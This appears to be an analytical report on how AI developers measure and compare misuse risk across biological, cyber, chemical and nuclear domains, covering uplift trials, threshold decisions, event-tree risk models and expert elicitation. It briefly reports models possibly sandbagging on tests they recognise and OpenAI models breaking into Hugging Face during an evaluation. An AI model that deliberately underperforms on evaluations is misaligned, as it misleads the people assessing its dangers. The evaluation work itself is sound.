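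### What newer models have changed

Every model in the laboratory trial is now several generations old, so the planning result is almost certainly out of date. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on two long automated tasks that require designing a complex process from beginning to end. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. A novice with that model would probably write a better plan than the participants did in 2025.

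It is much less clear whether the novice would do better in the lab. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while human experts average 22%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model on the same test. None of these newer results comes from beginners doing physical experiments. When the novices were struggling, o3 had already outscored most experts on questions of this kind, so a still higher score is weak evidence that novices would now succeed.

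Automation could make a novice's own laboratory skills matter less. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which the research company Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. A simulation leaves out most of the ways real experiments go wrong, but this one examines a route to harm that the 2025 trial could not, in which the model directs equipment and the person mostly watches.

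#### Tests with experts

For novel weapons, developers need to know whether a model can substitute for a rare specialist, and they rely heavily on specialists' opinions to find out. Anthropic asked a panel to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0, meaning no help beyond a textbook or simple search, to 4, meaning insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Those who had also rated the previous model thought the new one was equal or worse. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

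The experts thought the model was strong at reviewing research and weak at judgement. It kept returning to the same ideas, presented guesses as calculations and made optimistic plans that it revised only when someone objected. Users who knew enough to object caught the errors, and the others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suspected the same problem among their novices.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates each work with a language model expert for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That is a warning sign, because the threshold for novel weapons concerns teams that lack such specialists. However,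 Anthropic ran no teams without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed.

Anthropic partly filled that gap by asking the nine participants, seven of whom said the task would have been impossible without the model. It did something similar with Mythos 5.2 in November, in two research scenarios with a 16-hour limit. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the slightly older Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

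People are poor judges of how much a model helps them. Over the eight weeks of the 2025 laboratory trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped, while those with models became less convinced that they were helping. The feasibility scores are therefore better evidence than the participants' impressions. They suggest that the model speeds up a lot of expert work but does not yet produce plans that other experts think would succeed.

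#### The current threshold findings

Anthropic treats its leading models as having crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. It took this position on Mythos 5.1 and again on Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026). In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He also doubts that tests of this kind will catch a sudden advance before it happens.

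The finding on known weapons reflects caution as much as measurement. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, so it applies the safeguards anyway and may spend less time on the question in future. This is sensible for safety, but it means the public will learn less about how much the newest models help novices, which is needed to compare domains.

The finding on novel weapons was a close one. In June, Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. That is near Anthropic's February threshold ("significantly help") but further below its August one ("functionally substitute"). A developer can therefore report that its models have not crossed a threshold even when they add a good deal to what a capable team could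 do.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that most of the case rests on people's ratings and that Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts. With a panel that small, replacing one or two experts could change the median rating.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to its system card as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Scores on the biology tests for High capability fell slightly from the previous model's, while scores on the biology tests for Critical capability rose slightly overall. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

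SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently before its release, also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. Its most useful finding was that, with the external filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2% of the requests in one test of hazardous behaviour, while OpenAI's previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Further biological testing therefore led OpenAI to change the model, even though the capability scores were unsurprising. Developers that already assume their models are dangerous may learn more by testing their safeguards than by measuring dangerous capabilities again.

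### Cyberattack

Researchers can usually let a model attempt a whole cyber task, because the task takes place on computers. According to a May 2026 figure from the AI Security Institute, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone doubles every few months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in a year.

A measure of this kind shows how quickly models are improving, but longer tasks are not necessarily more harmful. A model might spend eight hours on a puzzle that is of no use to criminals. The measure also has no control group of hackers working without AI, so it shows what models can do but not how much they help a criminal who already has good tools.

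In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April. Epoch found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The gain in discovering flaws was less clear.

Progress in exploiting security flaws helps attackers more than equal progress in finding them would. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, whereas attackers need to turn a flaw into a way in, and can often use one that is already public but not yet repaired everywhere.

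Later models have improved further. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 was far ahead of its Opus 4.8 model on tests of skills like exploitation, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. By September, there was less doubt that models could discover new flaws. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working exploits for them. This is harder than solving practice exercises because specialists have examined such software for years.

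In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI's model may have been much more dangerous than Opus 5.5, but the two companies' statements do not establish this, because OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's phrase describe different things and the companies ran different tests.

Cyber also has evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which showed that their skills worked on a real company's systems. No biological test result has been confirmed this way. CSIS notes that Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. AI made the intrusion possible but also helped the victim respond, and a score for hacking ability measures only the first effect.

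Public evidence that AI has changed what is possible is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Models can do much of the work of a cyberattack themselves, experts have watched them do it on real software, and criminals already use them. In biology, the best experiment found that AI gave novices at most a modest benefit, though it tested models that are now old. This difference in evidence does not settle whether AI adds more expected harm through cyberattacks or through biology.

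### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons is thin. CSIS reports that by 2025 the AI Security Institute had found models scoring above experts on a variety of chemistry and biology tests, which shows that the models have knowledge but not that they provide uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists the tests behind its joint biological and chemical rating under only biological headings.

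Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 included three chemical weapons experts. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches the description of a 3 on the panel's scale, and the third gave it a 0. That gap is almost as wide as the scale allows, and three people are too few to tell whether it comes from the model, the scenarios or the experts.

The two higher ratings still matter because the biologists' median was only 2. Developers who use biological results in place of chemical ones assume that a model will not be much more useful in chemistry. Three ratings are too few to disprove that assumption, but they are a specific reason for developers to check it with a larger panel, as supporters of separate chemical tests have asked.

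The published material on nuclear weapons is mostly argument. In a 2025 paper summarised by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry and civilian nuclear plants, and might make a secret programme harder to detect. Both effects are plausible, but they concern governments, so the usual tests of novices would miss them. CSIS cites no experiment that measures either effect. The US government's tests of Anthropic's models might help, but their results are not public.

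Radiological weapons get even less attention. CSIS leaves them out of its comparison of domains, and no developer appears to have published a trial comparing what people can do in this field with and without a model. This lack of results isn't evidence that AI adds little. A developer might still reasonably expect AI to add little where materials are the main obstacle, but that expectation comes from the threat model, and almost no test results support it.

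### Why the scores do not share a scale

These results have so little in common that a developer would struggle to compare them when deciding where to send its specialists.

| Evidence | Result | Compared with | What still separates it from a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: laboratory trial | 5.2% of novices finished, against 6.6% | The internet without AI | Materials, equipment, a complete project and an attack |
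| Biology: planning trial | 63% of marks, against 25% | People without the model | All the physical work |
| Biology: virology questions | About 61% correct, against 22% | Human experts | A user who can apply the answers, then all the physical work |
| Cyber: length of tasks | Doubling every few months | Earlier models | A target whose failure would cause severe harm |
| Chemistry: expert ratings | Two experts impressed, one not | The experts' own standards | Materials, production and an attack |

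Expressing every result as a ratio would not make the results comparable. The planning trial's ratio of 2.53 is based on marks, while the cyber trend's ratio of 2 every few months is based on hours. To compare them, a developer would need to know how much an extra mark or hour raises the chance of a serious attack, and no test in the table measures that.

The tests also use different baselines, so they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measured uplift, by comparing people who had AI with people who did not. The virology test compares a model with experts, so a high score shows that the model knows a lot, not that its users can do anything new. The cyber trend compares new models with old ones, so it could rise steeply while criminals gain little, or level off after models have already given them everything they need.

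Safeguards also affect how much uplift users get. SecureBio leaves refused answers out of its scores, and Hong and colleagues switched off the filters, so their results describe what a model could add if its safeguards failed. An ordinary customer would usually get less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biological and cyber safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. One capability score covers both, but Fable's safeguards reduce the uplift available to the public.

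The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to put such results on a common scale in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested models for seven kinds of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical misuse, and persuasion, and sorted the results into three zones. Green means routine release is acceptable, yellow is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and red means the developer should stop. No model reached red on any risk. All were green for cyber offence, and most were yellow for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow.

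Developers can use the colours to decide what to do next within a domain, but comparing colours across domains can mislead because the tests measured different things. The researchers measured persuasion by whether models changed people's opinions, biology largely by whether models answered difficult questions correctly, and cyber by whether models completed attacks in a test environment. They also set the threshold for yellow separately for each test. On the chart, persuasion and biology can seem equally dangerous and both more dangerous than cyber, but a stricter threshold for cyber would have changed that order even with the same models.

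The colour alone also hides the uncertainty about biology. "We cannot rule out yellow" reflects missing evidence, whereas persuasion was rated yellow because of a measured effect on people. A developer might respond with another study for biology and better safeguards for persuasion.

The colour ratings go out of date quickly. In July 2025, no model in the study had crossed even the early-warning line for cyber offence. Fourteen months later, OpenAI gave its highest cyber rating to Astra. A company that used the 2025 chart to set the next year's testing budget would have ranked cyber near the bottom.

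CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Researchers who ran these tests in every domain would have a consistent baseline, and they could see whether a model that gives novices little help still helps a government. But if a model raised the success rate by ten percentage points both among novices doing laboratory work and among criminals breaking into company networks, the uplift would be identical, and a developer would still need to know how likely the attacks that might follow are and how much harm they would do.

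## Whether event trees can compare the risks of attacks

Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have gone wrong before, working out how often each one fails, and combining the results. Several groups have tried the same approach on terrorist attacks and, more recently, on attacks that use AI. If it worked well enough, developers could compare biology and cyber on a single scale of expected damage.

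### How an event tree works

Suppose a factory's cooling pump fails once in every 100 times that workers switch it on, and its backup fails once in every 10. An event tree starts with workers switching on the pump and splits by whether it works. The branch where it fails splits again by whether the backup works. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path.

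| Scenario | Arithmetic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The pump works | 0.99 | 99% |
| The pump fails and the backup works | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Both fail | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

If losing both pumps would cost $5 million, the expected damage is $5,000 each time the factory needs cooling. The factory can calculate this from its records for each pump, even if it has never lost both.

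The answer of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the failures are independent. If both pumps run on the same power supply, one power cut can stop them both. If the backup fails half the time when the main pump has already failed, both will fail once in 200 times, five times as often. An engineer therefore needs the probability of each step given everything that happened before it.

Event trees are a central tool of probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that became well known in the 1970s through studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The methods are most useful for very harmful events that are too rare to assess with ordinary statistics.

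Bioterrorism is rare and potentially very harmful, but there are no records of it comparable to the maintenance logs that show how often a pump fails. Unlike a pump, an attacker can also choose another path when defenders block one.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on research and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered three methods, chose probabilistic risk assessment, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA) in January 2006.

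The department's analysts assessed 28 biological agents with a 17-step event tree. The steps ran from a group's decision to attack, through its preparations and the authorities' chances to stop it, to the detection of an attack. Specialists supplied a probability for every branch, including those that represented a terrorist's decision. Separate models estimated how many people would die at the end of each path.

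For each agent, the analysts multiplied the probability of every scenario by the deaths it would cause and added up the results. They then divided each agent's total by the total for all 28 to get its share of the risk. With only two agents, causing 30 and 10 expected deaths a year, the shares would be 0.75 and 0.25. The main product was a ranking of the agents by these shares.

Each agent's tree had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a later review. If an agent was used, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and might kill tens of thousands of people, so it contributed a few millionths of an expected death. The ranking came from adding up these tiny quantities, and nobody could check any of them against experience.

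Even so, the department had an easier job than an AI developer comparing biology with cyber, because its analysts used the same 17 steps for all 28 agents and measured the harm from each in deaths.

### The National Research Council's objections

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) was fairly favourable. The review committee had heard two days of briefings but had not yet seen the full assessment. It found that DHS had mostly followed accepted practice in fields such as nuclear and chemical safety. It recommended that DHS state clearly what the assessment was for, better account for attackers who react to defences, and give officials more help in choosing between defences. None of its recommendations concerned mathematical errors.

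The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) was much harsher. The committee found "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results", needlessly complicated probability models, and models far more detailed than the data supported. It advised against using the BTRA for decisions until DHS had corrected these faults.

#### The formula for repeated attacks

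The clearest mistake was in how DHS allowed for a group that attacks again after a success. Suppose each further attack succeeds with probability $\lambda$ and the group stops at its first failure. Counting the first success, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the answer is 10, but the department's formula gave 1.25 and a corrected version from its contractor gave 91. The Council chose 0.9 only as an illustration and did not claim the BTRA had used it.

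#### Complexity and missing evidence

For each branch, DHS asked its specialists for a distribution of possible probabilities rather than a single value, to reflect their uncertainty. It then drew values at random from these distributions and solved the tree 500 times for each agent.

The Council considered this unnecessary. If a specialist thinks the chance of a step is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected number of deaths is the same as if the specialist had answered 20%. The Council recommended asking for one probability per branch, which would make the model easier to build, explain and check.

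It also recommended fewer steps. The full tree for a single agent needed at least 5,448 distinct probabilities, but the published count of biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 was only 33, so almost all the detail had to come from judgement. Splitting an attack into more steps helps when there is evidence about each step, as there is for pumps. Without such evidence, it replaces one guess with many and makes the result look more precise than it is.

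The mathematician Alan Washburn, an outside reviewer, gave DHS similar advice in *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), telling it to "keep it simple." He did not think DHS had yet produced the rigorous method the president had asked for, but he called the assessment "a remarkable accomplishment" given the size of the task and the time available.

Washburn also noticed that the published ranges for each agent were too narrow, because they reflected the specialists' uncertainty about the probabilities but not the effect of chance. After two identical releases of a contagious disease, one outbreak might die out while the other spread widely. Anyone who cares most about the worst outcomes needs to see that variation, which is largest for contagious diseases.

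#### Shares instead of totals

The Council's most important objection for comparing domains was to converting expected deaths into shares. It gave the example of a cheap new detector that, together with better emergency procedures, cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The country would be much safer, but each agent's share would stay the same.

For the same reason, nobody could use the BTRA's published results to compare biology with anything else. The shares would add up to 1 whether bioterrorism were expected to kill ten people a year or ten thousand.

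### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the 2008 report in a technical review. It accepted many of the suggestions for later editions but rejected the advice to stop using the 2006 results. It found only three passages in the draft that might describe real mathematical errors, and conceded one of these errors, in the formula for repeated attacks.

According to the department, that error did not affect the ranking. The formula changed the estimated frequency of attacks by the same proportion for every agent, so the error cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total. If they had published expected deaths instead of shares, the error would have changed the figures by a factor of one half, far less than the Council had suggested.

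This is a good defence of the ranking within biology, but not of a comparison between biology and cyber. An error that halves the figure for every biological agent leaves the agents in the same order, but it also halves biology's total, which could move biology below cyber.

DHS defended the shares by saying that its customers had wanted them. A White House official had told the committee that relative priorities were useful to him. The department could also restore the totals at the "push of a button." That addresses the complaint about presentation, but not whether the totals would have been believable.

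DHS had a stronger answer on uncertainty. It was right that officials needed to know how unsure the specialists were, even though the spreads did not change the expected number of deaths, as the Council said. If DHS had asked for single probabilities, officials would have received a firm ranking from 1 to 28 and might have taken small differences seriously.

DHS also complained that the committee had reviewed the wrong medical model. The committee had criticised a model of how disease spreads as too complex for the data. DHS replied that this model was a proposal for its 2008 edition, and that in 2006 it had used a model of that type for only six of the 28 agents.

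The reply mentions another check, which the Council had barely discussed. The department had also ranked the agents with a simpler scoring method, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities from the event trees. This is some reassurance that the ranking did not come entirely from the complexity of the event trees, but it also raises the question of what they added. Because the same department did both analyses, both could rest on the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists.

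Outsiders cannot fully settle this dispute because the assessment is classified, and DHS pointed out that even the Council's peer reviewers could not read it. On the public evidence, DHS seems right that the Council overstated the number of mathematical errors. The Council has the stronger argument that the assessment is too detailed and that reporting risks as shares hides their size. DHS (2008) promised in October to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

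#### A poll of seven specialists

The department also wanted to show that other experts accepted its general approach. It commissioned Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a research centre on terrorism risk, to review the literature and poll leading risk specialists. DHS (2008) published their letter as an attachment to its reply.

Five of the seven specialists agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for studying terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using them alone but wanted to add other methods rather than abandon probabilities.

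The poll is decent evidence against rejecting the whole approach, but not evidence that the BTRA was sound, because the specialists gave their views on the methods in general and were not necessarily familiar with the BTRA.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Ezell and von Winterfeldt developed their defence in a journal article with three other authors, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the BTRA. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, used a formula that reduces an event tree to three parts:

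$$\text{Risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C.$$

$P(A)$ is the probability of an attack, often called the threat. $P(S \mid A)$ is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, or the vulnerability. $C$ is the consequence of a successful attack. If there is a 10% chance of an attack, half of such attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 billion, the risk is $50 million.

Ezell and colleagues admit that the probability of an attack is the hardest part to estimate. They argue that officials already rely on such estimates but express them in words, which can be worse. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility." One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.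 Using numbers would have exposed this disagreement, though it would not have made anyone better informed about Yugoslavia.

Ezell and colleagues also observe that people find it easier to compare probabilities than to state them. A specialist who has no idea how likely a nuclear attack is may still be confident that an attack with radioactive material from a hospital is more likely.

Knowing which attacks are more likely could be enough to rank domains if specialists could also say how much more likely they are. The order alone is not enough, because the less likely attack may be more destructive. If one kind of attack is 100 times as likely as another but does a thousandth of the damage, its expected damage is a tenth as large, whatever the actual probabilities are. Developers also need to know how much AI adds to the danger in each domain, so they need a ratio between domains for that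 increase as well as for the original danger.

#### Cox's objections

The risk analyst Tony Cox had already criticized the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argued that it ignores links between its three parts, that risks calculated with it cannot simply be added together, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

Invented figures can illustrate the first objection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a well-funded group is planning an attack. If one is, there is a 20% chance this year of an attack costing $10 billion. If not, the only possible attackers are amateurs, and there is a 2% chance of an attack costing $1 billion. For simplicity, suppose every attack succeeds.

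The average chance of an attack is 11% and the average cost is $5.5 billion. The risk is $1.01 billion, but multiplying the averages gives only $605 million because it ignores that the more expensive attacks are also more likely. Another threat, with a known 8% chance of costing $10 billion, has a risk of $800 million. An analyst who multiplied the averages would wrongly rank the other threat first.

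An event tree can avoid this mistake if its first branch separates the well-funded group from the amateurs. The formula can also avoid it if analysts use the average damage from the attacks that would actually occur. But analysts have to notice that the chance of success and the damage are linked. Such a link is likely in both biology and cyber, since people with more money and skill tend to succeed more often and do more damage.

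Adding risks together also gives the wrong total when one loss makes another worse. A city with two power lines may be barely affected by losing one, but could go dark if it lost both. Scoring each line separately would leave out most of the danger.

Cox's remaining objection is to officials using the scores to decide where to spend money. A large risk is not necessarily the best place to spend it, because there may be no good way to reduce that risk, and the same is true of testing budgets. Cox preferred models in which defenders predict an attacker's best response before choosing their defences.

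The argument continued for years. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) wrote that nobody had shown that the three-part formula gives better results than chance. Gerald Brown had served on the Council's committee, so participants in the BTRA dispute were now arguing both sides in the journals.

Brown and Cox's complaint is serious but hard to act on, because any method for predicting very rare attacks will take a long time to validate. They thought the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment "depends on how it is done," so they did not reject all of it.

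### Two models of AI misuse

Supporters of similar methods have since turned to AI. They want to estimate what a test result means for the world outside the laboratory.

#### GovAI's bioterrorism model

Luca Righetti's report for GovAI, which Anthropic cites in its case for biology, covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The BTRA uses thousands of probabilities, but his model has six main inputs: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

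Righetti compares a world in which AI gains no new abilities with one in which it gains two. The first is coaching people well enough that another 10% of those with a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject could make a virus in a laboratory. The second is helping people write attack plans that a panel of experts would call satisfactory. He assumes that developers and governments add no new safeguards.

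Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Without the AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
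| Righetti: deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti's central estimate is that the two abilities would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. If AI could also help identify dangerous new viruses, he estimates that total deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

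The reviewers' figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had his report when they made their estimates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. His main figures are also medians, the middle values of the ranges, whereas expected damages are an average. The average is higher than the median when a range stretches much further upwards than downwards, as these do. The figure of 14,000 may therefore understate the expected damages that his own assumptions imply.

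The model's results apply only if AI has the two abilities, and the model does not estimate how much today's AI adds. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant increase in the share of novices who succeeded, but it could not rule out an increase of ten percentage points.

No test of an AI model can measure other inputs. Righetti, for instance, assumes that AI would double the share of people who try to make a virus, except in the most highly trained group. A laboratory trial can show what people can do, but not how many of them would want to cause an epidemic.

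GovAI concludes that the two abilities together would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it compares an average annual loss with a threshold for the size of a single disaster. The conclusion is still reasonable, because Righetti's central estimate for a single epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, far above OpenAI's threshold. His annual average matters instead for deciding how much effort the risk deserves.

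#### SaferAI's cyber models

The research organisation SaferAI led a broader attempt for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model estimates the expected economic loss per year from the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage.

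For each kind of attack, the team first estimated the loss with little or no use of AI from threat intelligence and past cases. It then asked how each of the four factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a particular score on two standard tests of hacking ability. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total loss.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine models. They answered once, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. For all nine models, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible answers.

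In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time increased the expected loss. The loss was much higher still if AI could reliably complete every task in the two tests. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions "at this time", and want critics to challenge the individual estimates.

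The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other quantities have no such limit. Disagreement also grew as the AI abilities became more advanced, so the models' estimates are least certain for the systems that developers most need to assess.

The simulated experts gave lower estimates of the total risk than the human experts did and were more confident in them, but that confidence is not evidence of accuracy. Without the simulated experts, however, the team would have needed many more hours from specialists, whose time developers also have to ration.

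The models also depend on a link between test scores and real attacks, which is based on judgement rather than on observing criminals. This link will stop being useful once AI systems get full marks on the tests.

The biological and cyber projects had some contact. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which explains SaferAI's general method, thanks Righetti for advice or review. It also thanks Vicki Bier, one of the two specialists who had reservations in the 2008 poll.

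### Comparing the results across domains

None of these models was designed to rank domains, and their results are hard to put side by side.

| Model | What it covers | Unit of the result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRA, 2006 | 28 biological agents | Share of total expected deaths | One agent with another |
| GovAI | One route to an epidemic | Deaths per year | With and without specified AI abilities |
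| Murray and colleagues | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Economic loss per year | With and without AI at a given test score |

The difference in units is the smaller problem, because a developer could convert deaths into dollars. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, and the developer could try another value to see whether the ranking changes.

Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. Righetti leaves out attacks by governments and attacks with diseases that do not spread between people, and GovAI says these need separate analysis. Nine kinds of cyberattack do not cover all of cybercrime either. If one domain has nine scenarios and the other has one, the first may look more dangerous only because more people have worked on it.

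Uncertainty is the largest obstacle to this comparison. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure were $500 billion, AI would have to increase it by 20% to match the $100 billion a year that it would add in Righetti's biological scenario. But across the range Righetti considers plausible, the whole risk from that scenario, including the part that exists without AI, runs from about $10 billion to about $2.5 trillion a year. Biology could therefore rank far below cyber or far above it.

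A comparison within one domain can be reliable despite this kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows how many people would try to cause an epidemic, but in Righetti's model the same unknown number affects the risk with and without AI. He and his reviewers agree that the two abilities would multiply the yearly chance of an epidemic by about six or seven, even though each of their estimates of that chance could be several times too high or too low. Biology and cyber don't share an unknown in this way. If Righetti has overestimated the number of would-be attackers tenfold, correcting the error would cut the biology estimate to a tenth without changing the cyber estimate.

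Analysts who use the same structure can still disagree. GovAI notes that the scholars Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Comparing the models shows which inputs Bunn and Mueller disagreed about, although it cannot settle the dispute.

For now, a developer would be unwise to set its priorities by comparing totals from event trees, but it can use them to find out which assumptions its current ranking depends on. A company that ranks biology first, for example, could work out how many people would have to attempt an attack each year for that ranking to be right, and then ask specialists whether the number is believable. It could also identify which estimates further study might improve. A trial with novices could narrow the estimate of how many people can do the laboratory work, but another test of the AI model would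 do almost nothing to improve the estimate of how many would try.

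## How far expert judgement can rank threats

Most of the probabilities in an event tree for terrorism come from specialists' judgement, so analysts can skip the tree and ask specialists directly how likely each kind of attack is. If good judges agreed that a biological catastrophe was ten times as likely as an equally severe cyberattack, a developer would have a strong reason to test biology first.

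### How an elicitation works

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) gives detailed advice on how to run one, much of it drawn from the mistakes of an earlier survey.

When organisers choose experts, Booker and colleagues want a group that represents the whole field, not just the organisers' acquaintances. They would also ask people only about subjects they know, which makes ranking difficult because hardly anyone knows pathogens, power grids and nerve agents equally well. Experts also need more than technical knowledge. International Security's policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises American assessments for dwelling on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect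 terrorism. For example, a virologist may know how hard a procedure is but not who would want to attempt it.

Next, the organisers define the event precisely enough that everyone can later agree on whether it happened, for example "an attack that kills at least 10,000 people before the end of 2030". "A major cyberattack" is too vague, because it could mean closing a bank for a day or blacking out a country. To rank domains, the organisers must also use the same level of harm in each.

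When experts give their probabilities, Booker and colleagues advise asking for a best estimate first, then a low and a high one, along with the reasoning behind them. Experts who disagree have often made different assumptions and so answered slightly different questions. The answer scale should also let experts give very low probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. This clears up misunderstandings, but experts may also move towards the group's view without good reason.

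The method used to combine experts' estimates can decide which threat ranks first. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 10%, while all ten put the chance of an equally bad cyberattack at 0.5%. The cyberattack is 50 times as likely if we use the median estimates, but the biological catastrophe is about twice as likely if we use the averages. Expected damage is an average, so an analyst who trusts all ten experts equally should use the average, but must then accept that one expert's estimate decides the ranking.

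Finally, the organisers check *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about ten of them should occur.

### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. The experts answer the questions of interest and also "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

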